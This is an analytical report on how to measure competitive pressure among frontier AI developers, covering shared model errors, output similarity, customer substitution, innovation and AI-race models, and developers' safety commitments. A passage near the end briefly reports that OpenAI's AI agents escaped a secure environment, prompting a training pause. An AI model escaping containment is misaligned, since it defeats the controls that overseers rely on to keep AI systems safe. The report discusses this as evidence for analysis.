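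Part of this pattern may come from mistakes in the tests. Suppose the answer key is wrong for five of 100 questions. Two perfect models would both score 95 and give the same answers to the five questions marked wrong. As models improve, faulty questions make up a growing share of their errors. Some wrong answers are also more plausible than others, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, and accurate models may choose only the most plausible ones. Neither explanation accounts for the extra agreement between models from the same company, because that comparison already adjusts for accuracy.

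Studies from 2026 suggest that the leading developers' models still share many errors:

- **Judging answers.** In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models had to pick the better of two answers. The errors of frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The correlation between a frontier model and an open one was only 0.07. On a second test, about safety, the Gemini models' errors were about as correlated as those of the open models.
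- **Failing together.** *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 frontier models. All 15 failed on 16 of 480 questions in one set and on 6 of 200 in a harder one. These are small numbers, but far higher than the correlations between pairs of models would predict, even with only one model per provider.
- **Forecasting.** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research.

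The forecasting result probably overstates how alike the models are. If three forecasters all give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, they will all make the same error, however differently they reasoned. The human figures come from other research, so the questions people answered may also have been more or less predictable than those given to the models.

The finding about 15 models failing together matters most to anyone who relies on several suppliers. Pairs of models can disagree on most difficult questions while all the models fail the same few. An average over pairs would hide those shared failures.

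Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants. Twenty firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When every firm used the same model, 75 per cent of applicants got no interview. When each firm picked one of 20 models at random, about 20 per cent got none. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent would have got none. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, though much less than independent decisions would have. Some applicants may be unsuitable for the job, so the share without an interview need not be zero.

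### Similar answers to open questions

Many requests have no correct answer, so we can't compare models' mistakes on them. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. The average similarity between two models' answers to the same request, measured using embeddings, ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Some wording was also identical. When asked to advertise phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

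These scores are higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but this is expected because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72.

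Some similarity remained after this correction. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, the level Jiang and colleagues treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors in some of the original answers, 90 per cent of them compared time to a river.

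A river is also one of the oldest metaphors for time, so people might give similar answers. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that most of the submissions came from AI. A study by Wenger and Kenett, cited by Kim and colleagues, offers a partial substitute. It found that on creative tasks, models' answers were much more similar to one another than people's were. Models' answers to open questions therefore seem unusually alike, though it is uncertain by how much.

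The similarity between models' answers also depends on how users phrase their requests. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other wordings, including one that told the model to act as a poet known for startling imagery. Excluding answers that were hard to classify, the most effective wordings cut the share of answers with the most common idea from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The number of different ideas did not clearly increase. Two models might therefore look nearly identical to a casual user but noticeably different to someone who writes careful instructions.

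### Likeness that competition did not cause

Models can become more similar without their developers competing harder. If two developers train on the same web pages, their models may learn the same errors. The developers may also buy training examples from the same supplier, or hire people with similar tastes to rate their models' answers. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and AI-written training text as possible causes of the similarity they found, but did not test either.

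Distillation is a more direct route to shared errors. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a second model learns to reproduce its answers exactly, the second model will get the same 20 questions wrong in the same way. But if its developer gives it away to hobbyists who would never have paid for the original, the two models will have almost the same errors and hardly any customers in common.

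There is some evidence that models with common origins behave more alike. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, pairs of models with the same base architecture chose the same wrong answer 7.6 percentage points more often than other pairs. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues, who traced similar behaviour across model families to shared training text, distillation and similar methods of shaping models' behaviour. Kim and colleagues also found that an old Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

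Goel and colleagues compared models only across developers, partly to keep distillation from distorting their results. This excludes similarity between a company's own models, but not similarity that arises when a developer distils a competitor's model, as some Chinese developers reportedly have done.

Similar skills, like similar capability profiles, are weak evidence of copying, because the developers may simply share the same goals. A shared mistake about an obscure fact is better evidence of a common source, because no developer would try to produce it.

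Imitation can still increase competitive pressure later, because paying customers may switch to the copy if it is good and cheap enough. In that case similarity causes competition, and researchers who find the two rising together could easily mistake the effect for the cause.

### Where lost customers go

Economists usually treat products as competitors if buyers switch between them. One measure of this is cross-price elasticity, the percentage change in sales of one product divided by the percentage change in another's price. If developer A raises its price by 10 per cent and developer B's sales rise by 2 per cent as a result, the cross-price elasticity is 0.2. It is zero if B's sales don't change, and negative if the products are complements.

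Another measure is the diversion ratio, the share of a product's lost customers who go to a particular rival. Suppose A raises its price and loses 100 customers, of whom 60 go to B, 10 go to C and 30 stop using AI models. The diversion ratio is 60 per cent to B and 10 per cent to C.

The diversion ratio and the cross-price elasticity can give different impressions because the elasticity depends on the rival's size. Suppose A raises its price by 10 per cent and 60 of its customers switch to B. If B had 1,000 customers, that is a 6 per cent increase and the elasticity is 0.6. If B had 10,000, it is a 0.6 per cent increase and the elasticity is 0.06. B is equally important to A in both cases, so the diversion ratio is usually the better guide to A's closest rival.

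Diversion can also be lopsided. Most customers who leave a small developer may go to the market leader, while hardly any who leave the leader go to the small developer. A similarity score can't show this because it is the same in both directions.

### New models and the users they attract

Developers of closed models rarely change the price of an existing model, so economists have few price changes to study. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) instead studied how releases of new models affected daily use on OpenRouter between January and April 2025. If a new model substitutes for an old one, use of the old one should fall as people adopt the new one.

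Like Demirer and colleagues, Fradkin found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to bring in new use. Gemini 2.5 Pro also seemed to bring in new use, but total use of OpenRouter grew about fivefold during the study, which could have made it hard to spot customers leaving other models. The model was also free at first, with limits on each customer's use.

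Claude kept many of its customers even though a rival model was cheaper and scored higher on a coding benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60 per cent (without its extended reasoning mode), while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 73 per cent. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities the benchmark missed, a stronger brand, or better integration with coding tools. How secure Anthropic was depends on the explanation, because a rival can copy a quality that users like but may struggle to win over people who choose by brand.

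Fradkin also found that four popular apps each used a mix of models. In the coding apps Cline and Roo Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most used model and Gemini 2.5 Pro was a strong second. SillyTavern, where people chat with fictional characters, relied mostly on DeepSeek and Claude, while the chat app Shapes Inc favoured small, cheap models from Google and Meta.

An app's mix of models could mean that its users switch freely, that they use each model for a different job, or that different users stick with different models. Only free switching would make the models close substitutes. The heavy reliance on one model in the Azure records is a reason to doubt that free switching is common.

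A buyer on OpenRouter can switch models by changing one line of text, according to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026). Customers who stay with a model there probably do so because they prefer it or have tuned their software to it.

### Open and closed models

Estimates of how buyers respond to prices are rough. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models priced 10 per cent lower had only about 0.5 to 0.7 per cent more use on OpenRouter. This finding comes from comparing different models, and cheaper models are often weaker, so we can't infer from it how use would change if one developer cut its price.

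In the student paper *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tried to estimate that response from 27 weeks of data. Prices of individual models hardly moved, so Lisk grouped each developer's models into up to three products: flagship, balanced and value. A product's average price changes when customers switch between its models, even if no developer has changed a price, so Lisk used statistical methods to reduce the resulting bias.

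The average cross-price elasticity was 0.126 between two open products or two closed ones, and 0.008 between an open product and a closed one. If the price of a closed product rose by 10 per cent, use of another closed product would rise by about 1.3 per cent, and use of an open one by less than 0.1 per cent. This is consistent with the slow response to the large price gap between open and closed models in 2025.

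Lisk decided in advance to divide the market into open and closed models. The estimates show that this division matters, but dividing by price or use might have worked just as well. The result also depends on how many potential customers are assumed to buy elsewhere. Assuming somewhat more of them raises the ratio between the two elasticities from about 13 to 52, and if the assumed number is higher still, the model breaks down. The data end in February 2026, before Chinese open models came to dominate OpenRouter, so the barrier between the two groups may have weakened since then.

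Lisk also estimates that a 10 per cent price rise would reduce a product's own sales by only about 8 per cent. If so, developers could have earned more revenue by charging more. They may have kept prices low to win customers early, as Lisk suggests, or the estimate may be too low. A different assumption about outside customers raises the estimate to 11 per cent.

### Tastes that change with the request

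Caoui used votes on LM Arena to study what makes people prefer one model's answer to another's. The data cover the summers of 2024 and 2025, and the main estimates use about 85,000 votes on conversations in English. In this model, the value of an answer to a user has four parts:

value = (style of the answer × taste for style) + (ability of the model × taste for ability) + other qualities of the model + chance

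A model's ability is measured by benchmark results and a few technical features. Its style includes length, tone, reading difficulty and the use of tables or lists. Style preferences vary by person and by request, so the same person can want a table when comparing laptops and plain paragraphs in a wedding speech.

A voter can choose either answer or reject both. The chance of choosing answer A is

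exp(value of A) / (exp(value of A) + exp(value of B) + 1)

where the 1 stands for rejecting both. If A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.5, the voter chooses A about 51 per cent of the time and B about 31 per cent.

Caoui let tastes vary with the request by turning each request into an embedding and reducing it to the three numbers that best predicted which features voters wanted. The usual method keeps the numbers that best describe how requests differ, but three of those would have captured less than 6 per cent of the variation.

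Voters valued a model's general knowledge for every kind of request. They valued models with higher coding scores more for maths and coding, but less for at least half of requests for writing, casual conversation or information. Tables helped when people wanted information or practical advice, but could put them off in writing tasks. People mostly agreed on how much ability mattered for a given request, while their tastes in style varied more from person to person.

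Models from different developers differed considerably in style. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini put tables in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of their answers, while Anthropic's models rarely used them. Over time, OpenAI's models became easier to read and Anthropic's came to use more complex words. Models from two developers could therefore have the same benchmark scores but appeal to different people.

Caoui estimates that the benefit to users rose by 38 per cent between July 2024 and July 2025, if people chose the best model for each request. Greater ability accounts for 61 per cent of this rise, and changes in style for the rest. Style mattered more for practical advice (44 per cent) than for coding (29 per cent).

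If these estimates are right, two models may be close substitutes for coding but poor ones for writing a letter, so a single figure for their similarity will depend on what customers ask for. Maths and coding made up 21 per cent of the conversations on LM Arena, but about 8 per cent in OpenAI's data on ChatGPT. Caoui adjusted for this difference when estimating the benefits.

The votes show which answers people like, but not which products they would buy. Voters don't pay, don't know which AI model they are judging, and lose nothing by choosing a different one each time. Caoui's model therefore leaves out prices, brands and the trouble of switching, and Caoui used it to estimate benefits to users, not diversion. But style preferences seem to affect real choices. After launching GPT-5, OpenAI brought back the less capable GPT-4o because some users preferred its style.

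### Three developers and their nearest rivals

In this invented example, a company's nearest rival depends on how similarity is defined. Alder and Cedar sell expensive closed models to large companies. Birch trained its model partly on Alder's outputs and lets anyone download it. Birch's and Cedar's models are relatively strong at writing, and Alder's is relatively strong at coding.

| Definition | Alder's nearest rival | Birch's nearest rival | Cedar's nearest rival |
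|---|---|---|---|
| Product description (similarity score) | Birch (0.92) | Cedar (0.93) | Birch (0.93) |
| Capability profile (similarity score) | Cedar (−0.80) | Cedar (0.50) | Birch (0.50) |
| Mistakes (error consistency) | Birch (0.70) | Alder (0.70) | Alder (0.25) |
| Substitution (diversion ratio) | Cedar (55%) | Alder (12%) | Alder (50%) |

The descriptions are so alike that a single new press release could change which rival is nearest. By capability profile, Cedar is Alder's nearest rival, but only because Birch's profile differs even more from Alder's.

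Substitution is the right definition of similarity for studying pricing power. If Alder raises its price and loses 100 customers, 55 of them go to Cedar. A merger with Cedar would let Alder raise prices and keep those 55 within the merged company. A merger with Birch would give Alder much less reason to raise prices, even though Alder's and Birch's models make many of the same mistakes.

To find out whether two models tend to fail on the same questions, we should compare their mistakes. Suppose a hospital uses Alder's model and wants a second one, from Birch or Cedar, to check its answers. All three models are right 80 per cent of the time, so Alder's gets 20 of every 100 questions wrong. Birch's model, which has an error consistency of 0.70 with Alder's, would also get about 15 of those 20 wrong, while Cedar's would get only about 8 wrong. The hospital should choose Cedar's model, preferably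 after testing both candidates on its own kind of question.

None of the four definitions is a good measure of whether AI research is narrowing. Capability profiles come closest, but Raman and colleagues' theoretical model included two developers with almost identical capabilities and no methods in common. It would be better to compare the methods in developers' technical papers, after checking that the comparison rates papers as similar when experts do. Even then, it would miss any methods the developers keep secret.

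## Do these indicators show the pressure that developers act on?

How close two developers are does not show how much pressure each puts on the other. In theory, firms try hardest to improve when they are level with each other, but firms may also stay level for years because none of them has much reason to try. A low displacement rate is just as ambiguous. To tell strong pressure from weak, we need evidence of what developers do when a rival catches up.

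### Level firms try hardest

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) models an economy with two firms in each industry. Either the firms have equally good technology or one is a single step ahead. The more a firm spends on R&D, the sooner it is likely to advance a step.

A firm that is ahead earns a profit of π, and a firm that is behind earns nothing. Two level firms each earn half of π if they collude fully on price, and nothing if they compete fully. The strength of competition, Δ, is the share of π that a level firm gains by moving ahead, so it runs from 0.5 (full collusion) to 1 (full competition). The rates at which firms take steps are

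level firm: *n* = √(*h*² + 2Δπ) − *h*

laggard: √(*h*² + *n*² + 2π) − *h* − *n*

where *h* is the rate at which a laggard catches up just by copying, without any R&D.

Stronger competition makes level firms try harder, because being level is less profitable than before and they gain more by pulling ahead. It makes laggards try less, because catching up would only bring them level with their rivals, which is now less profitable.

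The results below are for π = 0.3, meaning that a leader keeps 30 per cent of the industry's sales as profit. Rates are in steps per year, and the laggard's rate leaves out copying.

| Competition | Copying (*h*) | Level firm's rate | Laggard's rate | Time with one firm ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full collusion | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 60% |
| Full competition | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% |
| Full competition | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 59% |
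| Full competition | 0 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 83% |

The model can produce an "inverted U", in which innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. When competition is weak, firms are level more of the time, and more competition spurs level firms to innovate. When it is strong, one firm is usually ahead, and more competition mainly discourages the firm behind. The effect is small with *h* at 0.2. Total steps a year, including copied ones, rise from 0.608 under full collusion to a peak of 0.616, then fall to 0.600 under full competition.

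A leader in this model does no R&D, but only because of the assumption that the laggard automatically learns the previous technology whenever the leader takes another step. The lead can therefore never exceed one step. In Olmstead-Rumsey's model, where leads can grow, secure leaders innovate somewhat more. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether a secure leader does less R&D.

Aghion and colleagues found an inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation in data on 311 companies listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations, and competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation peaked where margins averaged about 5 per cent of sales. Because innovation can also affect margins, they used changes in competition caused by privatisations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's merger authority,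 and still found an inverted U.

It would be hard to place AI on this curve, because the margin of a developer that spends billions on training depends mostly on whether we count training as a running cost or as an investment. Higher markups also go with more displacement in Bessen and colleagues' data, so a high margin need not mean that a leader is safe from displacement.

### Why crowding can mean less effort

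In the model, more competition leads to wider gaps between firms on average. Evenly matched firms try harder to get ahead, so one of them soon does, and the other then takes longer to catch up. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in their data, where productivity differed more between firms in the more competitive industries.

A lasting fall in the gap between developers could therefore mean that competition has weakened or that copying has become easier. In the second and third rows of the table, competition is equally strong, but copying is easier in the third (*h* rises from 0.2 to 0.5). One firm is ahead 59 per cent of the time instead of 75 per cent, which an outsider would record as crowding. Yet level firms innovate about 30 per cent less often, and laggards less than half as often, because a lead is worth less if a rival can soon copy it.

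Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *Slowing Business Dynamism and Productivity Growth in the United States*, used a similar model to study the reverse change, a slower spread of knowledge from leaders to followers. At first, firms try harder, especially those level with their rivals, because a lead lasts longer. But then one firm pulls ahead in more industries, and concentration and markups rise. Productivity growth may speed up and then slow down, much as it did in the United States between the mid-1990s and the 2010s. In a more detailed version of the model, the slower spread of knowledge was the main cause of the decline in American business dynamism.

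Knowledge seems to spread quickly among AI developers through published papers, staff who change employers, and distillation. This may explain much of the crowding on Arena. If American companies prevent distillation, then under this theory the leading developers would race harder and those behind them would fall further back. Crowding would then decrease while pressure among the leaders increased.

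In the model, two developers that are level at a given moment have more reason to compete hard than a leader and a distant laggard. The gap between first and second place is therefore worth watching from month to month, even if its trend over several years is hard to interpret.

### Trading safety for speed

Effort in these models means R&D, but a developer can also save time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

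The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the other teams, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is worth the same to a team as a disaster.

When every team knows all the capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is

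lead over the second team / *e*

or 1 if the lead is larger than *e*. Suppose the top team has a capability of 1.5, the second team has 1.4, and *e* is 0.5. The top team chooses a safety level of 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.1, for an expected value of about 0.1. Letting the top team win is worth 0.2 × 0.5, which is also 0.1, so the second team has no reason to cut further. If the top team were any more careful, the second team would gain by overtaking it.

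Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and *e* is 1:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, partly because the top two are then likely to be closer together. With five teams instead of two, the average lead falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many others. Reducing enmity always lowers the risk. For five fully informed teams, halving it lowers the risk from 67 to 45 per cent.

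If this model is roughly right, the gap to the second developer matters much more for safety than the gap to the tenth. Public rankings could then do harm by showing developers how close their rivals are, although developers can test each other's released models anyway.

The model covers a single race with one prize. Real developers release AI models several times a year and can lose customers over a careless release, so they have some commercial reason to be careful. The percentages depend on invented inputs and are not forecasts.

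### A leader that has to keep running

The most serious problem with using displacement to measure pressure is that a leader may keep its place only by improving quickly. On Epoch AI's index, a leader that stopped improving with a 3.5-point lead would be caught in three months by a rival improving at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. A rival improving by only 2 points a year would need 21 months. If the leader improves fast enough to stay ahead, the displacement rate is zero in both cases.

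Firms can also displace each other without acting under competitive pressure. Two developers with fixed release schedules, one in spring and one in autumn, could swap first place twice a year even if neither paid any attention to the other.

Dividing the lead by the rival's pace, as in the example above, is already more informative than counting changes of leader. Prices, release dates, spending and margins can help as well:

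| Evidence | Leader under pressure | Secure leader | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | Fall faster than costs | Fall more slowly than costs | Selling cheaply to win early customers |
| Release intervals | Shorten after a rival's release | Follow the leader's own plans | Splitting one big release into several small ones |
| R&D spending | Keeps up with rivals even as returns fall | Depends on expected returns | Hopes of a breakthrough |
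| Profit margins | Fall | Stay level or rise | A shortage of chips, or heavy investment |

A price cut is weak evidence of competitive pressure unless we also know the developer's costs, which outsiders rarely see. If the cost of serving a million tokens falls from $6 to $3 and the price falls from $10 to $5, the margin stays at 40 per cent. If the price fell to $4 instead, the margin would drop to 25 per cent, which would be better evidence that a rival forced the cut.

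Release dates are public, but we should also check how much each release improves on the last. A developer that used to gain 8 benchmark points every six months and now gains 4 every three months is releasing twice as often but improving at the same rate.

### What developers say about pressure

Developers' staff have described this pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing progress at the frontier. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, who are both well placed to know what pressure their companies face. People who worry about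 the race were more likely to sign, so the number of signatures doesn't measure what most employees think.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he hoped the leading developers would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (which develops Grok) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded favourably the same day. Parekh (2026) notes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Nvidia sells chips to all the competitors, so it has an obvious interest in the race continuing.

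Six days after the essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that an agreement to progress more slowly than the companies would under competition harms consumers, because it makes paid subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs say that the companies coordinated largely on 12 September. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they also cite the employees' statement from July as an early sign of this coordination. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

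Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for a waiver. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

Economic models give some support to both sides. In Aghion and colleagues' model, technologically level firms innovate less when they collude, though they collude on prices rather than the pace of research. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, an agreement to stop cutting safety makes everyone better off if the race is dangerous enough. A joint slowdown could therefore hurt subscribers in the short run but reduce the risk of disaster.

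Displacement alone would also be misleading during a successful slowdown. If every developer slowed by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same, and the displacement rate would fall because they had cooperated, not because one had become dominant.

These public statements are decent evidence that developers feel pressure, but the developers may be exaggerating it. Blaming rivals gives a company an excuse for its own haste. The leading company also has something to gain from a joint slowdown, because it would be ahead when the slowdown began.

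Developers' written safety policies are more specific. OpenAI said in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force in early 2025 similarly allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the total risk.

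Clauses like these show that developers expected rivals' behaviour to matter to their own safety decisions. They permit the companies to lower their safeguards, but do not show that either did. They also depend on how careful a rival is, which neither displacement nor similarity measures.

### What developers have done

The best-known evidence of a change in testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to assess its newest models, compared with several months before. One person who tested GPT-4 said they had been given six months. People familiar with the process blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation.

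Both explanations could be true. Automated tests can do in an afternoon what once took people weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't always mean less testing. But some dangers take time to find even with fast tools, especially when testers have to work out what to look for. We would need to know how many hours testers worked, what they covered and whether they asked for more time.

Developers have also taken steps that seem to go against their competitive interests. In late September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its AI agents again escaped from a secure environment. ABC News reported that OpenAI also said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts. Evidently, the company could still pause despite competitive pressure. But a short pause may do little harm to a company's competitive position, and a company can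 have several reasons for delaying a share offering.

Amodei's essay also included a promise that outsiders can check. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, with offices, badges and company laptops, whatever other developers did. Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had made such arrangements by mid-November. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model, so this is weak evidence of whether either company would give up a lead.

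### Closing some models and opening others

Developers also change how openly they release their models. Meta let anyone download the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026. OpenAI moved partly the other way in August 2025, releasing open models called gpt-oss while keeping its flagship models closed.

*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why such changes could be a misleading measure of pressure. In its model, an established developer sells to a company that builds an app, and a rival developer arrives later. Openness makes the established developer's AI model easier to adapt, but some of the information it reveals makes the rival's easier to adopt. Meanwhile, the app company gains experience with the first AI model, which gives it a reason to stay.

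The developer's best response depends on how valuable that experience is:

- If it is worth little, the developer can't keep the customer at a reasonable cost. It opens up fully, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave.
- If it is worth more, the developer still charges a high fee but restricts openness to make leaving harder.
- If it is worth a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and opens up again, though not fully, so that the customer uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it.

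The same rival can therefore make a developer more open or less open. Meta may have closed its best model because it felt threatened, because it thought it finally had something worth charging for, or for safety reasons. We can't tell which from the direction of the change. Knowing how prices changed at the same time would help, since Xu and colleagues' model links openness to fees.

### Pressure from outside the product market

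Some of the pressure on developers comes from investors and large contracts rather than from competition for customers. ABC News described Anthropic and OpenAI in September as racing towards potentially record-breaking share offerings, and investors who pay a high price for shares expect fast growth. Anthropic has also committed to buying computing power from Google and Amazon, so it would need rapid revenue growth even if its rivals made no progress.

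Developers also compete for researchers. In June 2025, Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Whether or not the figure was accurate, a company with few customers for its models can put pressure on rivals by hiring their best people, and neither usage data nor leaderboards would show it. They also wouldn't show the pressure from a developer that reserves a chip factory's output, which slows its rivals without taking any of their customers.

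Governments also add pressure. The White House does not want the United States to lose its lead over China, which makes it harder for American developers to slow down even if they all agree to. Amodei suggested starting with an international ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He thought it would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to set a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve themselves. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage.

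The hope of a lasting lead may matter most. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI developers, says that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which might put the first to do so out of its rivals' reach. In the earlier table, this is like moving from the second row to the last, where laggards can no longer copy. Level firms innovate 29 per cent more often in the last row than in the second, although customers switch no faster. Developers might therefore compete hard for a lead that does not yet show in market shares.

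### How to test an indicator

An indicator of pressure is useful only if developers behave differently after it changes. To evaluate crowding, we could check whether a developer releases its next model sooner, or tests it for less time, after its lead over the nearest rival shrinks. For displacement, we could check for the same changes after a developer loses first place.

The unit of study would be a major release. For each one, researchers would record:

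1. the developer's lead, or how far it was behind, three months before the release;
2. the number of days since its previous major release, and how much the model improved;
3. the number of days between testers' first access to the finished model and its release;
4. the number of hours that testers worked, and how much of the testing was automated.

Researchers should compare each developer mainly with itself, since some companies always release more often than others. They should also use the scores that were public at the time, because a developer can't react to a gap that appears only when someone revises the index a year later.

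The main danger is reverse causation. If developers release models more often for some other reason, each new model has less time to pull ahead, so gaps shrink and the leader changes more often. Crowding and short release intervals would then occur together even if no developer had reacted to a rival. Evidence would support crowding as an indicator if testing time fell from, say, 30 days to 20 in the months after a gap halved, but gaps did not shrink after testing time fell. If testing time usually fell first, crowding would be a result of the rush and not useful as a warning.

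It would be more convincing to compare leaders that a rival's new model narrowly overtook with leaders that a rival's new model just failed to overtake. Luck often determines which group a leader falls into, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. If only the leaders that lost first place hurried their next release, losing it probably caused the hurry. If both groups hurried equally, having a close rival may matter more than being ranked first or second.

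Government intervention can distort release dates. Parekh writes that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. A 20-day delay would lengthen a 90-day release cycle by 22 per cent, which would look like falling competitive pressure. Researchers should mark such episodes and check whether the results hold without them.

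Release dates and index scores are easy to collect, but there are few of them. Four developers with four major releases a year would provide 48 observations in three years. Even if these were all independent, the test could reliably detect only a correlation of about 0.4 or more, so it could easily miss a weaker but still important effect.

Information about testing is harder to get, because developers would have to publish when each model was finished, when testers got access and how long they worked. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI may be able to record these dates, and could also ask staff whether a rival's release changed the schedule.
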